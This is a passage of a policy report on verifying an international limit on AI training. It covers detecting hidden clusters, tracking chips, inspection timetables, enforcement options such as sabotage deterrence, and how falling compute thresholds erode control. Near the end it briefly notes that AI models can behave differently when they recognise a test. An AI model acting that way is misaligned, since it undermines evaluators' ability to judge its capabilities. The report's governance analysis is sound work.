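MIRI expects that such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would reveal it. With 20,000 sites, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one even if the chance of finding each one was only one in 6,700. They would then have to connect that site to the others, because a single small cluster is legal and its owner could deny doing anything wrong. MIRI hopes inspections would find evidence of the links.

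This protection is much weaker for smaller runs. The 290 H100s that could reach MIRI's own limit in 100 days would make up only 19 clusters of 16, or around 40 if slow connections doubled the hardware needed. With the same chance at each site, inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one cluster.

### Data centres under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether undeclared data centres could be hidden underwater. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs commercial ones off Hainan. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kilowatts, while a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced government could supply that power and would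 find cooling easy. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need frequent repairs by hand and nobody can open a sealed capsule on the seabed.

Once such a cluster was running, it would be hard to find. In most coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than it varies naturally. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 km away, so they would usually have to be placed inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need sonar to identify the source.

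The construction of a seabed data centre would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the kind of power cable needed. Most of these ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify those that stop broadcasting. Relatively few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. Repair ships would also have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can come and go. Their findings suggest that inspectors should focus mostly on land, although a cable laid before the agreement could give no warning.

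### Tracking new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips will remain possible for longer than finding old ones. A search gets harder as the sites get smaller, but inspectors can follow a chip from the factory whether it ends up among 100 others or 100,000. The supply chain also has few places to watch. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

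If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. That hidden stock could only shrink, as chips broke down or inspectors found them, but it could still become more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third. After a year, the remaining chips could train 2.7 times as many equally capable models in the same time as the original stock could, or train one in 37% of the time.

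A lower limit on training also requires more accurate records. To be sure that fewer than 290 chips were missing from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.0015% of them. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, which makes this easier because inspectors can count them as they count nuclear fuel assemblies. The difficulty is theft and false paperwork, since 290 H100s, at eight to a server, fill only 37 servers, or about one lorry-load.

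The smuggling of American chips is cause for concern, but it is not a fair test of this system, because buyers did not have to register the chips or let inspectors count them. A country might also evade tracking by building a secret chip factory, although Koopmanschap and Barten think this is currently infeasible for the most advanced chips. Such a factory would be easier to build if older, simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which could be harder to track because they are much more numerous and widely scattered than data-centre chips.

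It is easier to set a deadline for tracking chips than for searching for them. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that approved carriers move the chips in tagged shipments with digital paperwork, and report any consignment that does not arrive within a set time. CSIS designed this rule for American export controls, but a treaty could also use it. Suppose carriers had to report a missing shipment within seven days, and a thief who began installing the chips immediately needed 30 days to install 10,000 H100-equivalents and three more to perform 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would then have 26 days between the report and the end of the computation. They would know how many chips were missing and where they were last seen, but would still have to find them.

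## Confirming an alarm and acting in time

After an alarm, inspectors have to check that the instrument is working, ask the operator for an explanation and visit the site. Governments then have to decide whether someone broke the agreement and, if so, stop the training. The earlier examples allowed 30 days for all of this, which is optimistic by the standards of past agreements.

### Inspections at short notice

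The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets a timetable for investigating a suspected violation. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. The convention's Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The table gives the latest time for each later step, calculated from the hours in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), an American government guide for companies.

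| Step | Declared site, days after notice | Undeclared site, days after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 2 | 2 |
| Inspection begins | 2.1 | 5 |
| Inspection ends, with preliminary findings | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Executive Council receives the final report | 36 | 39 |

Undeclared sites take longer partly because the two sides may disagree about the boundary of the inspection area. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, they have 72 hours at the site to agree on one. If they can't, the host government's proposed boundary applies, but it must include everything the inspectors asked for.

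Nobody has tested this timetable in a real case. The OPCW, which enforces the convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. It also warned that missing paperwork could seriously delay one. Of 193 members, 51 had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas.

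Even if everything went to plan, the timetable would be fast enough only for long training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s. If inspectors gave notice in the first two weeks, they could finish their visit before the run ended, but governments would have to act on the preliminary findings because the final report would come too late. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 7 hours on the same chips, so it could start when the inspectors gave notice and end before they arrived.

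The notice also gives a violator time to save the model. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying 1 terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes, so 12 hours is enough for more than 50 copies. The convention lets inspectors check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. That may be adequate for barrels of chemicals, but a person could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

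Asking the operator for an explanation first has the same drawback. American rules give a company five working days to answer a question about its compliance with the convention. At a declared data centre, it would be safer to stop the suspicious computing and secure the saved copies of the model before asking anything.

### Iran from 2002 to 2006

Governments can take much longer to agree on a response than inspectors take to collect evidence. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed two secret nuclear sites. The IAEA reported the following year that Iran had done various kinds of undeclared nuclear work. According to Kerr, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency's board did not formally find Iran in violation until September 2005. The agency's statute then required the board to notify the Security Council, but the board did not set a date for doing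 so.

On February 4, 2006, the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the council. The agency's director general wrote to the council the same day, and the UN Secretary-General forwarded the letter to its members (Annan, 2006). Russia and China had supported the vote in return for a promise that the council would not decide whether to act until after the board's March meeting. On March 29 the council gave Iran until April 28 to suspend enrichment, according to a timeline by the German broadcaster DW. Iran announced on April 11 that it had enriched its first uranium, and the council imposed sanctions on December 23, according to an AFP timeline published by SBS.

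The referral therefore came three and a half years after public exposure, and the first sanctions came more than four years after it. The June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which the IAEA lists in its chronology, came almost 23 years after the exposure. This record supports Cochran's argument that a month is too short for diplomacy, and his doubt that even the one-year goal for low enriched uranium would give timely warning.

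Some of the time was useful, because Iran suspended most of its enrichment work from November 2004 until January 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. Talks about a prohibited training run could help in the same way, but only if the training stopped during the talks. A response can also weaken monitoring. After the referral, Iran ended its voluntary cooperation, and within eight days the agency had removed the cameras and seals that Iran was not legally required to accept.

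In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's team is optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state, even if AI chips remain in use. Governments eventually found the will to punish Iran, but that took far longer than most of the training runs in this report would.

### False alarms across thousands of sites

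The dispute over Iran concerned one country, but inspectors enforcing a low training limit might begin with hundreds of suspects in many countries. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper estimate is that 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to hold 100 H100-equivalents. If one of them is breaking the rules and inspectors screen them all with a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, the test will flag about 300 innocent sites and, at best, the guilty one.

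If inspectors only had to look for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would be at most 1,325 candidates and about 13 false alarms. As algorithms improve, smaller sites become dangerous, and there are many more of them, so the number of false alarms increases even if the test stays equally accurate.

Further checks can narrow the list. The table shows this for 30,000 sites, assuming that each check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, and that the checks' errors are independent.

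| Number of checks, all of which flag the site | Innocent sites still on the list | Chance that the violator is still on the list | Chance that a site on the list is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 81% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 73% | 96% |

Three checks would give governments good evidence but would miss the violator more than a quarter of the time. Real checks would do worse because they share some causes of error. For example, a cryptocurrency mine can look like an AI data centre in both satellite images and electricity records.

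If the second check is a visit, it takes a lot of staff. Ten teams, each visiting one site a week, would need 30 weeks to inspect 300 sites. To finish in two weeks, the inspectorate would need about 150 teams.

How sure governments need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let p be the probability that a site is guilty, c the cost of acting against an innocent site, and h the harm from failing to stop a real violation. If acting would certainly stop the violation, it is worthwhile when

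p × h > (1 − p) × c

After one check, h would have to be more than 333 times c, and after two, about 4 times c. A government that considers a dangerous model catastrophic might reasonably pause a site for a day after one check. The same evidence could not justify bombing the site, because 300 innocent sites would look equally suspicious.

### Responses agreed in advance

Governments can save time by agreeing on a response in advance. At a declared site, they could install a controller that cuts power to the chips if an alarm lasts more than a few minutes. Of the responses considered here, only this one could reliably stop a 7-hour run.

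Mistaken shutdowns would be expensive but reversible. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2, shutting down 100,000 of them for a day would waste $4.8 million, and customers would lose services they might depend on. With 1,000 declared sites and a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each, inspectors should expect about one mistaken shutdown a day. Hackers would also want to control a shutdown switch, and few governments would want a rival to be able to turn off data centres that their hospitals or armed forces use.

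Expiring licences would work more slowly. A chip with such a licence would stop running unless it regularly received a new digital code, which its owner could get only by showing that the chip was in a permitted place and doing permitted work. A stolen chip would stop when its licence ran out, even if inspectors never found it.

A licence has to last less time than the training run it is meant to stop. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so monthly licences would be short enough. The same cluster would take only three days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so licences would have to last a day or two, and honest owners would lose the use of their chips whenever the renewal system failed. Licences would also not stop anyone using existing chips that lack the feature, or a government that could break the lock.

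Each use of sanctions, sabotage or military force usually needs a new political decision, which takes time. Daley suggests reducing this delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how the parties will respond, beginning with closer inspection or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Governments would still have to agree on the facts, but they would not have to negotiate the penalty.

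The next table compares these responses. The times are rough estimates, and those for sabotage and force assume that a government has already planned the attack and is confident of its evidence.

| Response | Time to take effect | Deadlines it could meet | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic power-off | Seconds to minutes | Hours | Lost computing and interrupted services |
| Expiring chip licences | Up to the length of the licence | Days or months | Idle chips until renewal |
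| Penalties agreed in advance | Weeks | Months | Lost trade and goodwill |
| New sanctions | Months to years | Months at best | Wide economic harm and less cooperation |
| Sabotage | Hours to weeks | Days or months | Damaged equipment and possible retaliation |
| Military force | Hours to days | Days or months | Deaths and possibly war |

Sanctions and trade penalties also do not physically stop a training run. They end a run only if the violator decides to give up, so they are mainly useful for discouraging governments from starting one.

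### Deterrence through sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could discourage governments from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country built superintelligence, its rivals' survival would be at risk whether or not that country could control the AI. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, so governments that expect this have little to gain from trying.

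They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A government would begin by spying on developers, and could then secretly degrade a training run or make its chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. They want rivals to make this ladder clear to each other so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

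The argument depends on sabotage being easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. These figures are for the largest data centres. A cluster of 290 H100s could fit in an existing basement, so defence gets easier as training needs fewer chips.

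A government acting alone can respond faster than the Security Council, but it first has to know that a dangerous project exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government may not find out in time. Chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when its R1 model surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret the signs, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying is also provocative, because agents watching a rival's progress can steal its methods.

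A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. They sabotage the project, and China retaliates. If officials instead overlook a real attempt at superintelligence, the threat of sabotage has failed to deter it. A government that fears a mistaken attack may also decide to strike first.

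Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. They also argue that inspectors could easily distinguish it from civilian AI and that it would be separate from the rest of the economy, both of which have helped verification succeed in the past. Their argument is reasonable for the first superintelligence project, if it needs one of the world's largest clusters. It is much weaker for a later violator who can reproduce the result with a hundredth of the chips, or for a company that trains models in the same buildings where it serves customers.

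Katzke and Futerman instead conclude that governments should use this visibility to verify an agreement. They fear that a country believing it could keep the conflict limited might attack and start a war between great powers.

Another reply is that deterrence does not require certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time was enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But false alarms weaken the threat. Suppose a government faces a probability q of attack if it builds a prohibited model and f if it does not. If an attack would cost it A and the model would be worth G, the threat deters it only when

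(q − f) × A > G

With q at 50% and f at 5%, the left side is 0.45A. If poor intelligence raises f to 30%, the left side falls to 0.2A, because good behaviour no longer offers much protection. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help governments leave ordinary AI services alone.

### When closer inspection creates more doubt

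Inspections reduce false alarms, but they also expose secrets. Daley compares a data centre to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. From this they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites its armed forces use.

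Daley thinks this can set off a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so other governments remain unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in those countries point to the doubt and demand more proof. That proof requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the first government's fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that is good at detecting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from the same data.

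The debate over a nuclear test ban had a similar problem. A country really could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers managed access as a partial answer. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion. This works less well in a data centre because much of the evidence is on the computers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the operator was complying, though they call the idea speculative.

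Daley proposes monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and that lets the country check what inspectors collected and kept. Independent experts would test claims about cheating under assumptions agreed in advance, making it harder for opponents to invent new doubts whenever an agreement was close. Rival countries would also test monitoring equipment together before negotiating. The scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether such monitoring would keep secrets safe from a hostile government.

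During an alarm, a dispute over which secrets inspectors might see also uses up response time. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this delay by requiring the host to give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. An AI agreement could go further and keep the suspect chips off until the two sides settle the terms of access. The operator would then lose money by delaying, and a guilty operator could not use the delay to finish training on those chips.

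## Keeping detection timely as thresholds fall

A timeliness goal depends on an estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs. If that amount falls to a third in a year, a violator can finish sooner or use a smaller site, and checks that are frequent enough today will be too infrequent. Governments can lower the compute limit, reduce the number of unmonitored chips, slow the search for better algorithms, or steer progress towards methods that need many chips. They can also accept that control will be temporary and use the time to prepare.

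### Lowering the limit on a schedule

Suppose governments review the limit every r years, and the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of g each year. A limit set at the current dangerous amount would soon be too high, so the limit has to start lower by a factor of g^r to stay safe until the next review. The table gives this safety margin for the rates discussed earlier.

| Time between reviews | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
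|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 years | 9 | 100 | 3,600 |

Governments also need time to agree on a new limit and bring it into force. If that takes six months, with yearly reviews and g = 10, the margin must be 10^1.5, or about 32. The margin also has to allow for a wrong estimate of g. If governments review the limit yearly and set a margin of 10 because they expect g to be 10, but it is actually 60, the margin runs out in less than seven months. Developers could then lawfully train dangerous models until the next review, and lowering the limit later would not remove those models.

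MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows its members to change the thresholds after it takes effect. Only a small number of governments must approve a change, so that they can act quickly. An agreement could go further and lower the thresholds automatically unless its members voted against it. If they deadlocked, the lower thresholds would take effect.

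The proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list set initial limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If limits had to be cut by a factor of 10 a year, the highest would have to fall to the lowest within three years. At a factor of 3 a year, this would take a little over six years.

Inspectors also have more sites to monitor as the computing power needed for dangerous training falls. If it fell by a factor of 10 a year, the smallest dangerous cluster would shrink from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 in two years, and the number of possible sites would rise from at most 1,325 to as many as 30,000. If it fell by a factor of 3 a year, these changes would take about four years.

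The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring. If g is 3, this limit also has to fall threefold a year, and would drop below one H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI's team expects that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. The team is unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and thinks that monitoring them would be wrong.

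Lower limits also burden lawful research. A run at the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would take one H100 more than nine months. If this threshold fell tenfold a year, it would be 10^20 FLOP after two years, which would take one H100 three days. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that training an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP. The draft makes exceptions for safe, specialised uses of AI, but someone would have to check that each run qualified.

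These cuts keep dangerous models illegal, but they leave inspectors less time to detect a violation at a large declared site.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, the number of hidden chips has to fall by the same factor to keep a violator's training time constant, so inspectors would have to find two-thirds of the remaining hidden chips every year. At a factor of 10, they would have to find nine-tenths. They might manage this at first, but it would get harder because they would find the least well hidden chips first.

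The small clusters that a treaty exempts cause the same problem, even if nobody hides them. Sixteen H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 10 each year, the same cluster could train one in six months after one year of progress, and in 18 days after two. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, the cluster would need about 200 days after two years.

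Governments can make the later search easier by acting before there is an agreement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from cloud companies instead. New chips would have to report their location securely in order to work. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep production in a few places, so inspectors would have fewer factories to watch.

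A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes how inspectors could monitor those factories by installing cameras, counting components at successive stages of production, and checking that manufacturers disposed of defective parts. Owners of monitored chips could still run existing models on them. This should preserve a legal market and make owners less tempted to sell the chips to smugglers.

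Monitoring equipment would probably cost little compared with the data centres. It might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the AI Futures Project's plan. Military secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Barnett expects some governments will have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let anyone track them.

A memory limit on unregistered clusters would also help, but it would raise the cost of illicit training only once. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, they would cancel that increase in less than five months.

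Ansari warns that if developers keep getting better at spreading training over many sites, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs. Ansari also cites a more sceptical argument by Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. Mueller's argument seems too pessimistic while dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, but it will become more convincing if an ordinary company's computers become enough for it.

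### Restricting research

Governments could also try to reduce g. MIRI's team argues that a limit on compute cannot hold for long if researchers are free to find ways around it. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need at least some restrictions on research.

If research slowed, thresholds could fall much more slowly. According to a guess in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. If each gain took three times as long, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 10. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making this research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion,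 the yearly factor would be 1.26, so the limit would need a margin of only 26% between yearly reviews, instead of a factor of 10.

Limits on chips would not slow research this much by themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. About half would still have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. The MIRI post estimates from a chart in the paper that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s. Researchers could therefore have developed most of them on clusters that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

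This finding probably understates the compute that researchers need, because published papers leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at larger scale. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The study covered only pre-training innovations, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. The compute used in experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s to develop, and limits on chips would slow research more.

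The draft treaty tries to exploit this need for larger tests. Developers would have to submit the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors, probably using automated tools, would check that it contained only approved methods. A secret research team could still try an idea on a small cluster, but could not test it at scale on monitored chips without revealing it.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on research but doesn't decide which research to ban. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful for finding secret projects. At known AI companies, software could check code for forbidden experiments and look for signs that someone was using an AI model to do forbidden research. The software would pass only suspicious cases to a person, which would protect trade secrets. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance, accept resident auditors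 like those at American nuclear power plants, and have several employees sign statements that no banned work was under way. Interviews and signed statements could start quickly, while most methods of checking how chips are used need more development.

The obvious objection is that governments would be policing science. Scher acknowledges that officials could use these powers to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate research or expand surveillance. MIRI's team calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defends them only because it considers the alternative worse. The team responds to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence could concentrate far more power in a few people's hands. This will not persuade readers who doubt that superintelligence is near, and even those who accept the argument should want independent courts to approve searches.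 Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

The research to ban is also hard to define. MIRI's team acknowledges in its post that it has no workable definition yet. Barnett's list of innovations includes byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces, which researchers introduced for machine translation in 2016. Their experiments took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in six hours. To stop this work, a regulator would have had to foresee that a modest paper on translation would later help to train chatbots. A definition broad enough to include such work would also cover much of computer science.

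The restrictions will also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A government can interview 500 people, but anyone can copy an AI system that does research, and smaller systems may run on consumer hardware. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can do it only on chips they know about. Research restrictions could gain more time than the other measures, but they are the least developed, and governments would have to introduce them before AI can do the research without people.

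### Allowing progress through monitored computing

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040 without halting AI development. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Most progress under this ceiling comes from larger training runs, while regulators slow algorithmic progress.

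Better algorithms can leak to a hidden project and reduce the compute it needs to train a dangerous model. Suppose developers want the benefit of a hundred times more compute. If they get it from better algorithms and the methods leak, a hidden project also becomes a hundred times more effective. If they get it by adding monitored chips, the hidden project gains nothing and still needs as much compute as before.

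The plan would require companies to publish their research, including new algorithms. Companies would then gain less from racing to find a new method, but any hidden project could read about it too. Regulators would therefore steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as very large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or methods that help only in very large training runs.

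One critic in the online discussion of Plan A feared that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Someone replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. A commenter in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* defends the plan by arguing that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the largest runs have been rare. That record comes from years when the leading developers kept getting more chips, as they would under Plan A. It is weaker evidence about a ban that made chips scarce and gave researchers more reason to look for methods that need less compute.

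A more serious objection is that the plan builds up a huge amount of computing power that someone could misuse if the agreement failed. The researcher Tom Davidson compares it to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project expects 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 1% of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in a day and a half. A country that expelled the inspectors could start a prohibited run the same day, a danger similar to the one Cochran saw in enrichment plants.

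Another participant in the discussion proposed the reverse, called Plan A*. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, because the participant expected a chip shortage to slow algorithmic progress too. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less computing power to misuse if the deal collapsed. But a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which matters little when monitored developers have hundreds of times more, would be a much greater threat if nobody else had many chips. Every improvement in algorithms would make it more dangerous.

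Setting detection deadlines therefore means choosing between two risks. Plan A gives inspectors more time to find hidden sites, because the compute a violator needs falls more slowly, but much less time to stop a violation at declared sites. Plan A would be reasonable only if declared sites had instruments that worked continuously and could cut the power automatically. Even these instruments would not help much against a government that decided to seize its own data centres and disconnect them.

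### Using a limited period of control

Supporters of Plan A do not expect any agreement to last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran soon collapsed. A hidden project might also succeed, though the AI Futures Project estimates this would take more than a decade. Finally, chips and algorithms may improve until university-scale hardware can train a dangerous model. At that point "trustless deals become impossible", because too many people could hide a suitable computer.

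The next table illustrates how many years it could be until 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, can train a dangerous model in 100 days. The last two rows assume that research restrictions slow a tenfold yearly fall in the computing power needed to a third or a tenth of its speed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | If the model needs 10^24 FLOP today | If it needs 10^26 FLOP today |
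|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2.2-fold | 3.8 years | 10 years |
| 1.26-fold | 13 years | 33 years |

MIRI's team wants a halt that could last for decades. On these assumptions, a halt could last that long only if research slowed to about a tenth of its present speed and dangerous models still needed far more compute than the draft's limit. Without research restrictions, planners should expect a few years of control and decide in advance how to use them.

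Pilz and colleagues give a reason to think even a few years could be useful. They distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The largest developers benefit from both effects, so they usually reach a new capability first, and others reach it later as costs fall.

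The delay gives governments some warning. If the largest developer uses K times as much compute as another group, and both have equally good algorithms, the other group will reach the same capability after ln K / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. For a group with a hundredth of the compute, the delay is about four years if g is 3, two years if g is 10 and 13 months if g is 60. Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities during the delay and share the results. These developers could also use their stronger models for defence, such as finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

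The warning is shorter, or absent, in several cases:

- A developer may publish a model's weights, or a thief may steal them, and others then have the capability at once.
- Smaller developers can catch up if more compute stops making a model more useful for a task.
- A specialised model, for instance in biology, may be dangerous without ever needing much compute.
- The developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after release.

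Even a long warning may not help if attack is much easier than defence. MIRI's team gives biological weapons as a possible example and concludes that adapting to dangerous AI would not be enough. Pilz and colleagues partly share this concern and want governments to restrict the spread of such capabilities early.

The argument also depends on someone being allowed to build the most capable models. That is true under Plan A, where monitored developers stay ahead of any hidden project and could discover a danger first. Under a strict ban, nobody can lawfully train a model above the limit, so a violator might be the first to reach a new capability. Governments would still have warning about any capability that models trained before the ban already had.

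### Signs that a goal has failed

Barnett cautions that there are no clear "points of no return", and that governments may realise only afterwards that they have passed one. But some failures are predictable, such as when a detection goal becomes impossible to meet because the response takes longer than the violation. Suppose the response takes 30 days and a dangerous model needs 10^24 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, then after 3.7 years, a cluster of 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in under 30 days. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, the cluster could do so after 1.8 years. From then on, inspectors would have to rely on noticing the preparations. Governments could calculate this date for every class of compute and update it at each review.

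They can also test their own assumptions. An inspectorate could have a separate team set up a few harmless hidden clusters and measure how long the searchers take to find them. If the searchers repeatedly missed clusters large enough to train a prohibited model, the goal for finding undeclared sites would be unrealistic. If a lawful developer matched a prohibited capability with less compute than the limit, the safety margin would already be gone.

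Scher suggests watching for AI models that improve without an obvious explanation. Under an agreement that restricts both chips and research, a marked improvement would suggest that someone was breaking one of the rules. This method requires access to the model, so it cannot reveal a project that keeps its models secret. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and researchers cannot yet predict precisely how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute should be. Scher therefore treats an unexpected result as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

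What a hidden project could achieve after several years is the hardest thing to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a violator might have. If this project reached or came close to a dangerous capability, governments would know that their estimate of hidden chips was no longer reassuring. The author has mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it seems like saying "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and sometimes like ordinary security testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems.

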